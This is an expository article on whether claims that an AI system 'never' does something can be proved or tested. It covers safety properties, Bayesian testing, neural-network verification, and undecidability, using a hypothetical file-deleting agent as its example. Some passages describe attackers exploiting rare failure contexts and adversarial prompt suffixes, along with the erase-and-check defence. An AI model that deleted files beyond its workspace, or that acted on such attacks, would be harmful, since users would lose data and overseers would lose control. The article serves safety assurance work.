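# Showing that an AI system never does something: proof, testing and prior probability

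## What it means to say that an AI system never does something

A universal safety claim about an AI system is the claim that a named behaviour does not occur in any context the system could receive. The context is everything that reaches the system before it acts: the prompt, the files it reads, the results its tools return and the history of the session. A single occurrence of the behaviour, called a failure, makes the claim false. Several fields have studied whether anyone can justify such a claim. Computer scientists ask which programs allow a mathematical proof. Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors ask how much testing would be enough. Philosophers since Hume have argued over whether a finite number of observations can support a claim about all cases, and what probability to assign such a claim before observing anything.

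Suppose a user asks a software agent built on a language model to tidy up a project. The agent writes a command, the computer runs it, the result goes back into the agent's context, and the cycle repeats. The developer claims that the agent never deletes a file outside its own folder, the workspace. Let x be a context, f(x) the command the agent outputs in that context, and F the forbidden set, meaning all commands that delete a file outside the workspace. The developer's claim is then that, for every context x, f(x) is not in F.

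Much of the difficulty is in defining F. If F is deleting a file outside the workspace, it may be unclear whether F includes emptying the file, moving it into the workspace and deleting it there, or writing a script today that the computer runs next week. Until a specification (a formal statement of what the system must or must not do) settles such cases, a tester cannot always tell a pass from a failure. The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes this complaint about developers who call a model safe without any idea of what they would call unsafe. One commenter replied that a metal rod in a car is just as safe whether or not a standard for such rods exists. That seems right about the rod, and the post's author agreed that some things are safe despite our ignorance. But anyone who claims that the rod is safe still needs to have some kind of breakage in mind.

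### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that the agent "never" deletes outside files may mean any of four things.

| Claim | In symbols | For the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | for every x, f(x) is not in F | no context whatever leads to an outside deletion |
| Restricted | for every x in a stated set S, f(x) is not in F | no prompt of under 50 words, in an otherwise fixed context, leads to one |
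| Rate | for x drawn from actual use, the probability that f(x) is in F is below p | fewer than one use in a million ends in one |
| Lifetime | f(x₁), …, f(x_N) all lie outside F, for the N uses the system will ever get | none happens before the agent's retirement |

The universal claim entails the other three, but none of them entails it. A restricted claim covers nothing outside S. A rate claim depends on both the agent and its operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the contexts it meets in actual use. An agent that satisfies a rate claim in an office can therefore stop satisfying it when the office connects it to email from strangers, even if its code hasn't changed.

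A system can have a low failure rate and still be likely to fail at least once over its lifetime. If uses are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in N uses is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). An agent that fails once in a million uses has about a 37% chance of getting through a million uses without failing, and about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through ten million.

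Safety engineers mostly work with rates and lifetimes. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a system as assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not exhibit certain harmful behaviours "or will do so very rarely", and gives once in a million demands as an example of "rarely". Its figures for commercial aviation show how a lifetime claim becomes a rate. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody anticipates one in the operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. That life comes to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower. Even a requirement this demanding is not a claim that failure never happens.

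The universal claim is useful even though the lifetime claim covers every use that will ever happen, because nobody knows in advance which uses those will be. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made this point with a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It could perform 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, and its users required every one to be right, although it would perform practically none of them in its working life. The file agent's owner is in the same position, or a slightly worse one, since some of the agent's contexts will contain text that other people wrote, perhaps to cause a deletion.

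### Safety and liveness

The developer's claim is what computer scientists call a safety property. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea informally in 1977, distinguishing safety properties, which require that some bad thing does not happen, from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions now in general use. It models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

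A set P of runs is a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite stretch that has no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite stretch has at least one continuation in P. A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable point and can't be undone. Once the agent has deleted an outside file, restoring the file from a backup does not make "the agent never deleted an outside file" true again. A developer's promise that the agent will eventually restore any outside file it deletes is a liveness property. No finite log can disprove it, because the agent may still restore the file later.

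Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "The agent finishes the job and deletes nothing outside its workspace", finishing the job is the liveness part and deleting nothing outside the workspace is the safety part. The division matters because the safety part is easy to satisfy on its own, since an agent that does nothing satisfies it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) calls such a program the silent plan, and it counts as permitted under a prohibition. Claims of "never" are therefore interesting only for systems that also do something useful.

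Safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) worked out this connection formally. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad thing. For the file agent, the invariant could be "The agent's process has no permission to write outside the workspace", provided that no step can grant that permission. To prove a liveness property, one looks for a quantity that decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease forever.

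Some requirements that people express with "never" are not safety properties in this sense. Pérez-Acle formalises "never reveal the secret" as the requirement that a program publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds. A program breaches this requirement if its output differs between a run with one secret and a run with the other, so nobody can detect a breach from the log of a single run.

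Rate claims are awkward too. *Probably Safe or Live*, a 2014 paper that extends the two definitions to programs with random steps, replaces the single run with a tree of possible runs and their probabilities. Under its definitions, a bound of the form "the probability of reaching this event, by way of those states, is at most 0.5" is a safety property. If the true probability exceeds 0.5, the part of the tree up to some finite depth already shows this. The same bound with "less than 0.5" is not a safety property, because the total probability can be exactly 0.5 even though the probability of reaching the event by any finite depth is below 0.5. Refuting even the first bound this way requires part of the tree with its probabilities, which a tester who watches single runs does not have. One deletion refutes the claim that the agent never deletes outside files, but not the claim that it does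 so less than once in a million uses.

### One failure against any number of passes

Universal statements never follow from singular ones, but singular ones can contradict them. Popper (1934) built a theory of science on that asymmetry in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. No number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. The universal claim about the agent implies that f(x₀) is not in F for each particular context x₀, so the claim is false if a tester runs x₀ and f(x₀) is in F. If the tester runs a thousand contexts and sees no deletion, the claim may be true, but it may also fail on the next context.

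A failure is also easy to prove to someone else. Pérez-Acle points out that a certificate of a violation need only be a number of steps, because anyone can run the program for that long and watch the forbidden act occur. The statement "at some point the agent deletes an outside file" is what *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a guarantee property, the complement of a safety property, and a finite part of a run is enough to confirm it.

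Popper conceded that people can dodge a refutation by changing a definition after the fact. For example, a developer who finds a forbidden deletion in the log might redefine the workspace to include the affected folder. Popper proposed a methodological rule that forbids such moves. In testing, the equivalent is to fix F before the first run.

Dijkstra's well-known version of the asymmetry is that testing can show that bugs exist but never that there are none. Hillel Wayne notes in the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that this is a little too strong as a statement of logic. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester who tries them all has proved it correct. Even with infinitely many inputs, the tests establish correctness for the inputs tried, which is a restricted claim whose set S is the list of tests. Dijkstra knew this, and objected that trying everything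 would take too long. At tens of microseconds per multiplication, the 2⁵⁴ cases in his example would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that a convincing demonstration has to use the internal structure of the mechanism instead of treating it as a black box, and for some systems such a demonstration does prove a universal claim.

### How many contexts there are

Suppose the agent's model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes) and accepts a context of one million tokens. The number of full-length contexts is then (10⁵)^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, and shorter contexts add almost nothing to the total. A billion computers, each trying a billion contexts a second since the universe began, would have tried fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Most contexts are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are also far too many to list.

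So the number of possible inputs to a model is finite, and people who call it infinite are usually speaking loosely. In principle, the universal claim about f is a very long list of separate facts. But an agent that runs without any limit has infinitely many possible histories, because another tool result can always arrive. These histories may still reduce to finitely many cases. If the model reads only the latest million tokens and the system keeps no other memory, every history presents the model with one of the contexts already counted. An agent that keeps notes in files of unlimited size has no such limit on its number of states.

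For a tester, a huge number of cases is much the same as an infinite number. Pérez-Acle notes that a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m states, so a program running undisturbed on it must repeat itself within 2^m steps, and if it has not misbehaved by then it never will. Even with a few hundred bits, nobody can wait that long. But the difference between huge and infinite matters philosophically, because the argument that universal claims have prior probability zero depends on there being infinitely many cases.

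### When the model samples

Up to this point f(x) has stood for one definite command. Language models commonly choose their words at random, from a distribution that they compute afresh for each token. The model assigns every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always positive. Every token therefore has a positive probability at every step, and so does every finite string of tokens, including the command that deletes the user's thesis. If that command takes 20 tokens and each has a one-in-a-million chance at its turn, the model writes it with probability 10⁻¹²⁰. Nobody will ever see that happen, but the probability is not zero. (Computers do round the very smallest values to zero, which is hardly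 a safety measure.) Taken literally, the universal claim is false of any model that samples in this way, and false for a reason that has nothing to do with how well its developer trained it.

The claim needs a different reading. It can be about a system whose decoder, the part of the program that picks tokens, is restricted. A decoder that always takes the highest-scoring token makes f an ordinary function again, and one that sets the probability of certain continuations to exactly zero can exclude a forbidden command. Or the claim can be about the whole system, so that the model may output any string as long as the operating system blocks the deletion. F is then a set of actions on files rather than a set of strings. Bloomfield and Rushby favour architectures of this general kind, in which simpler and better-understood components guard the AI component so that less depends on trusting it.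 The whole-system reading is probably the easiest to make true for the file agent.

The remaining option is a threshold, which requires that for every context x, the probability of a forbidden output is at most some small ε. With ε = 10⁻¹² and a billion uses, the chance of even one failure is at most 10⁹ × 10⁻¹², or one in a thousand, however the contexts are chosen. A rate claim gives no such protection, since it averages over contexts. An agent might behave perfectly except in one odd context, where it always deletes the thesis. If that context turns up once in ten billion uses, the agent's failure probability per use is 10⁻¹⁰, which most engineers would call excellent, but an attacker who learns of the context can cause a failure on every attempt.

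Sampling also makes a passed test weaker evidence, even about the input tested. If the agent deletes the file in 1% of its attempts at x₀, a tester who runs x₀ once has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### What passes do to a probability

Passing a test does not deductively establish the universal claim. Popper held that it does not make the claim more probable either, and denied that successful tests establish a theory as true "or even as merely 'probable'". Most people who test software reason otherwise. In the discussion under *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, one commenter argued that when the organisation ARC tested the language model GPT-4 and failed to elicit dangerous behaviour, this was at least Bayesian evidence that such behaviour is hard to elicit.

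Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior probability, the probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence, and arrives at a posterior probability, the one after it. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor,

where the Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

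Suppose for simplicity that the file agent either never deletes an outside file or does so in 1% of uses, independently each time. The developer gives the first hypothesis a prior probability of 20%, which is odds of 1:4. The agent then completes 300 uses, drawn at random from actual use, without deleting an outside file. This result was certain under the first hypothesis and had a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, under the second. The Bayes factor is therefore 1/0.049, or about 20, so the odds rise from 1:4 to about 5:1, and the probability that the agent never deletes an outside file rises from 20% to about 84%.

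Most of that rise comes from the choice of rival hypothesis. Against an agent that fails once in a million uses, the same 300 passes have a Bayes factor of 1.0003, and the 20% probability stays at 0.200 to three decimal places. A single failure has probability zero under the first hypothesis, so it makes the Bayes factor zero and refutes the claim, as Popper's logic requires. If the prior probability of the universal claim is zero, as some philosophers have argued it must be, no run of passes can raise it.

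## Proving a claim about a neural network for every input

A mathematical proof, the kind of demonstration Dijkstra asked for, can cover infinitely many inputs because it deals with the operations that every input goes through. For example, we can prove that x² + 1 is always positive without trying any values of x, because the square of a real number is never negative and adding one makes it positive. A trained neural network is also a formula, though a very long one, so the same kind of reasoning applies to it.

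Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, as described, meets a written specification for every input in a stated set. An engineer gives the neural network, a set S of inputs and a condition on the outputs to a program called a verifier, which looks for an input in S whose output breaks the condition. The verifier may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof shows only that the network meets that condition for inputs in S.

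### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks in this field contain units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the file agent has a guard, a tiny network that receives one number x describing a proposed deletion outside the workspace. The number lies between −1 and 1, and the guard outputs

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

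The operating system allows the deletion only if f(x) exceeds 0.6, so the developer wants to prove that f(x) never exceeds 0.6 on [−1, 1].

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Since x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

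The range [−0.5, 1] is correct but too wide to settle the claim about 0.6. Its upper end combines a first term that needs x = 1 with a second term that needs x to be 0.5 or less, and no single x does both. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that severe over-approximation leads such methods into "stupid mistakes", though it adds that they work well in practice. Still, the computed range always contains the true one, so a computed range entirely below 0.6 would have proved the claim.

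Splitting the inputs at 0 and 0.5, the two points where a unit switches on, removes the looseness:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x, so at most 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 |

The true maximum is 0.5, and the claim holds for every x in the set. The last row needs the algebra because interval arithmetic on that piece alone gives [0.5, 1] − [0, 0.5] = [0, 1], which is too wide to prove the claim.

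A method's success depends on the network's wiring as well as on the function it computes. The network g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)) has the same output as f for every x. Interval arithmetic on g gives [0, 1] for the inner unit, then [−0.5, 0.5] for the input to the outer unit, [0, 0.5] for its output, and [0, 0.5] for g. This proves the claim without splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Relusplitter that turns a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify, which makes the tool a good source of test problems for verifiers.

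### Case splitting and how verifiers limit it

Once a verifier has determined whether each unit is on or off, the network reduces to a linear function, whose maximum is easy to find. A unit needs no splitting if its input is positive throughout S or negative throughout S. Every other unit is undecided and has two cases, so n undecided units have up to 2^n combinations. The guard has two undecided units and four combinations, one of which is impossible because x can't be both below 0 and above 0.5. But if n separate inputs each feed their own unit, all 2^n combinations can occur. The networks in ACAS Xu, the field's oldest standard problem, issue turn advisories to aircraft on a collision course and have 300 units each. If all 300 were undecided, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

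Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the ACAS Xu problems in 2017 together with Reluplex, a verifier based on constraint solving. Reluplex treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables, adds the negation of the claim as a constraint, and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If no such values exist, the claim is true. Reluplex first solves the linear constraints, then repairs units whose output doesn't match their input, and splits a unit into two cases only when repairs keep failing. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, within a limit of about two minutes each.

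Bound propagation, the method behind the best current tools, replaces the two numbers of interval arithmetic with straight lines. On [−1, 1] the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(z) is at least λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Hence

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.5).

With λ = 0.5 the x cancels, so f(x) ≤ 0.75, and no other slope gives a smaller upper bound over the whole range. This is tighter than the interval bound of 1 but still above 0.6.

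The verifier now splits the first unit at 0. For x below 0, both units output 0, so f(x) = 0. For x above 0, ReLU(x) = x, and setting λ = 1 gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. These two cases complete the proof without splitting the second unit.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure on larger networks. It computes a bound for the whole set and splits the set if the bound is too loose. It then drops every piece whose bound satisfies the claim and splits the rest again. A good bound can settle huge numbers of combinations at once, but the worst case is still exponential. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, processes many pieces in parallel on graphics processors and adjusts slopes like λ by gradient ascent.

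### A certificate that holds with high probability

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the network's internals, so it can handle networks that are too large for branch and bound. It gives a weaker guarantee in return. Suppose a larger guard labels each input "block" or "allow". The engineer builds a smoothed guard, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input and returns whichever label is more probable under that noise. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if "block" has probability p > 1/2 at some input, the smoothed guard also returns "block" at every input within a distance of

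R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the centre of the noise a short way can change the probability of any event only by a limited amount. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

The engineer usually can't compute p exactly, so they estimate it by sampling. If the original guard returns "block" for all of 100,000 noisy copies of an input, then p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The theorem that derives the radius from p covers every point in the ball, but the value of p comes from a statistical test that can be wrong up to once in a thousand times. The certificate applies to the smoothed guard, so the developer has to deploy that one instead of the original.

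### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites this result among the computational limits on guarantees for AI. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Here a solution is an input that violates the property, so strictly speaking the NP-complete problem is finding a failure. No known scheme always gives a short proof when no failure exists, so the asymmetry between refuting and establishing a universal claim also applies to the computation required.

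The hardness proof needs little machinery. It uses 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a or not-b or c". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at a = 0 and a = 1. The claim "no input makes all these terms zero" is therefore true exactly when the clauses have no solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

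One problem set in the 2026 competition uses networks that encode 3-SAT formulas in this general way, with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems. Großmann acknowledges that worst-case results do not make every restricted case hard, and these random formulas were evidently not among the hard cases.

The problem is known to be much harder for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers transformers that accept or reject strings of symbols, and proves that deciding whether a given transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete. If accepting a string represents issuing the forbidden command, a transformer that accepts no string never issues it. Deciding this takes memory that can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer and, under standard assumptions,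 doubly exponential time.

The proof relies on small transformers that can check very long calculations. In a four-bit example, the transformer accepts only strings that begin 0000a#0001b#0010a# and continue counting up to 1111. At each # sign, the transformer uses attention, the mechanism by which one position in a text draws on others, to find the previous # sign, then checks that the number has gone up by one. With N bits instead of four, the shortest accepted string contains 2^N numbers.

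The construction then places many of these rows one after another. Attention can find the last block with the same number, which is in the same column of the previous row, so the transformer can also check each row against the one before. If each row records the memory of a simple computer with 2^N cells, the transformer checks a whole computation step by step. If that computation counts through every 2^N-bit number, the shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^N) symbols, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N. For N = 6, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ symbols. The transformer does fail on some inputs, but they are all too long to test.

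It is less clear how much of this carries over to deployed models. The theorem is about unique-hard attention, in which each position copies from the single highest-scoring position, whereas actual models take a weighted average over many. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends the simplification on the ground that real transformers often concentrate attention on very few positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the corresponding question about succinctness in ordinary attention to future work, and they call the evidence on whether transformers can learn such compact descriptions mixed. (If a transformer's arithmetic has no limit on its precision, verification can even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case.)

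The theorem also allows strings of any length. If the file agent reads at most a million tokens, any failing context is at most that long, and one run of the model confirms the failure. The search for a failure is then back in NP, provided the length limit counts towards the size of the problem. That is much better than EXPSPACE, but it still gives no reason to expect a fast general method.

### What verifiers proved in 2026

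The annual competition shows most clearly what the tools can do. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later the main track had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems. The winner settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

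That percentage depends heavily on who proposed which problems. One set of sentence classifiers supplied 1,080 problems, almost a third of the total, and the winner settled every one. Without that set its share is 91%. The proposers of several other sets had removed problems that a simple method could already solve. The individual sets are more informative:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that one proof covers | Proved / refuted / unsettled by the winner |
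|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | ranges of five flight measurements | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions | 6 / 6 / 0 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of a photograph | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel value | 123 / 0 / 77 |
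| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | changes to every pixel value, at five strengths | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | a box around variants of one sentence | 418 / 662 / 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. The winner proved all 18 claims about a network with 138 million parameters, probably because changes that small leave few units undecided. But it left 77 of 200 claims unsettled for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Those transformers had only two or three layers, and the proposers had replaced a standard component with one that is easier to analyse.

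A different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and the organisers gave it full marks. However, false proofs could have gone undetected, because the competition normally detects them only when another tool finds a counterexample, and the proposers had already removed most images with counterexamples.

ACT also received penalties on ten problems in other sets, so its perfect score is somewhat suspect. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. The runner-up strengthens the case for such proofs, because two researchers had the coding agent Claude Code build it over two months, and it settled 3,108 problems.

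Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy. One set of image classifiers was trained with a method designed for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the better of two networks trained for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value classifies 58% of images correctly. A verifier can prove that the answer stays correct under such changes for only about 35% of images.

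### From a small region to any context

Most of these proofs show that a network's answer stays the same in a small region around one given input. For the vision transformers, an image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and the proof allows each to change by at most 1. One proof therefore covers up to 3^3,072, or about 10^1,466, images, far more than anyone could test. But there are 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398, possible images, so the proof covers about one in 10^5,932 of them. Repeating it for 10,000 different photographs improves this to one in 10^5,928. The next photograph somebody takes will almost certainly fall outside the regions covered, although most of the images outside them are visual noise that no camera would produce. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) accordingly holds that evidence of robustness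 at given inputs cannot by itself justify a claim about the safety of a whole system.

The controller certificates come much closer to a universal claim because each proof covers the entire bounded state space. This is feasible because each state consists of only two to six numbers, whereas the file agent's context may contain a million tokens.

The sentence classifiers show a further difficulty with text. Their proposers generated variants of a sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers, and the proposers drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then had to show that a small network with 128 hidden units gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT. A new paraphrase may land outside the box, and a counterexample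 inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as still "largely out of reach" of verification tools. But we can still prove something about a system that contains a language model if the proof relies on a simple procedure around the model. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed one such procedure in 2023, called erase-and-check. It uses a filter, which may itself be a language model, to label prompts as harmful or harmless. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version with up to d tokens erased from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful. If the filter flags "delete my colleague's thesis", the procedure blocks that request followed by any suffix of up to d tokens, because one of the erasures restores the original request.

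With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this one-line proof covers 10¹⁰⁰ full-length suffixes, whatever network is inside the filter. It assumes that the filter always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It also covers only requests that the filter flags without a suffix, which someone has to confirm for each request. Each additional check is another chance to block a harmless prompt.

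### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the network

Branch and bound uses a network's weights but no explanation of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, might provide such an explanation and so shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation leads only to a weak bound or a long computation.

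In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on the performance of one-layer transformers that output the largest of K numbers. The direct proof runs the network on every possible sequence. For four numbers, each below 64, this takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. If the explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, much of the proof can instead check pairs of numbers, of which there are only 64², or 4,096. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could be used to measure how faithful an explanation was. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later work in the same framework by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

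These are bounds on average accuracy, and only a bound of 100% would prove that the network never errs. The main obstacle to tighter bounds is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. After the explanation has accounted for the pattern in the weights, the remainder looks like noise. A proof must assume that this noise causes the largest possible error at every step, and these assumed errors add up. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume typical noise instead of the worst case, but the result would then no longer be guaranteed for every input.

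## Undecidability and what it does and does not rule out

A verifier with unlimited time could settle any claim about a language model that reads at most a million tokens, because it could run the model on every context. Programs with loops are harder to check, since a loop can run for any number of steps. The file agent writes such programs whenever it tidies a folder with a script. No checker, even with unlimited time and memory, can correctly determine for every script whether it will ever delete a file outside the workspace.

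### From halting to deleting

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Suppose that some algorithm H could. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". If we run G on its own text, H's output is a prediction about G itself, so G loops if H predicts that it stops, and stops if H predicts that it loops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

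To get from halting to deletion, take any program M and any input w, and write this script:

1. Simulate M on w, without letting M touch any real file.
2. If the simulation stops, delete the user's thesis.

The script deletes the thesis if M stops on w, and otherwise never deletes anything. A checker that was right about every script would therefore determine whether M stops on w, for every M and w, which no algorithm can do. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*.

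Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. "Never outputs the word delete" is a non-trivial semantic property. "Has at most 100 lines" is not semantic, because two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs can differ in length, and a checker can decide it by counting the lines.

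### A script that waits for a counterexample

The scripts in the proof look contrived, but a short, readable script can cause the same trouble. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as in 8 = 3 + 5. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If the forbidden act is deleting the thesis, the thesis is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can currently prove that the script is safe.

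Testing doesn't help much either, because there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps. It examined every even number up to 2,000,004 and did nothing forbidden. He also ran a control program that misbehaves if it finds a square of at least one million, and the test detected the misbehavior at step 1,001.

### Certificates for violations and for compliance

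A user might settle for less than a checker that always answers, such as a rulebook that lists scripts as safe and gives a certificate for each one. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can check in finite time, though finding it may take any amount of time. By Pérez-Acle's asymmetry theorem, no such rulebook lists all the safe scripts and no unsafe ones. Every unsafe script does have a certificate of its violation, which is the number of steps it runs before the deletion.

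The reason is again the halting problem. If such a rulebook existed, we could take the script that simulates M and then deletes the thesis, and alternate between running M for one more step and checking one more possible certificate that the script is safe. Eventually either M would stop or a certificate would turn up, so we would know whether M stops, for any M.

Pérez-Acle proves that even violations have no general certificates for two other kinds of requirement. The first is that a program must not reveal a secret. Checking this means comparing the outputs of two runs, and a run that has published less than the other may only be slower. The second is that a program must eventually answer every request. If a request is unanswered so far, the answer may still arrive at the next step.

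He also shows how to construct a safe script that a given rulebook does not list. The script searches for a certificate that the rulebook accepts as proof that the script itself is safe, and deletes the thesis if it finds one. If the rulebook listed the script as safe, the script would find the certificate and delete the thesis, so a sound rulebook (one that never lists an unsafe script) cannot list it. The search then never succeeds, and the script never deletes anything. The script is only slightly longer than the procedure that checks the certificates.

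Mathematical proofs are certificates too, since a program can check them line by line. Suppose the rulebook lists every script that the standard axioms of set theory prove safe. If those axioms never prove an unsafe script safe, there is a safe script that they cannot prove safe. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. But the previous paragraph proves that this script is safe, assuming the rulebook is sound. Anyone who trusts the axioms can add that assumption as a further axiom and prove the script safe in the stronger theory, but there will then be another safe script that the stronger theory cannot prove safe. So a safety claim is unprovable only relative to a particular set of axioms.

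### What a time limit changes

If the operating system stops every script after T steps, the user only needs to know whether a script deletes an outside file within T steps. A checker can find out by running the script for T steps in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system where deletions do no harm. No checker that is always right can get the answer sooner for every script by reading the code instead.

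Pérez-Acle proves this with a script that runs the checker on the script's own text, then deletes the thesis if the checker answers "safe" and does nothing if it answers "unsafe". The checker's answer is wrong whenever it comes early enough for the script to act on it within T steps. To answer correctly, the checker must therefore run for roughly T steps, although the script's length grows only with the number of digits in T. He wrote such scripts against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the script for the full limit ever answered correctly. Those that failed included one that ran the script for half the limit and one that searched its text for the forbidden command.

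### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

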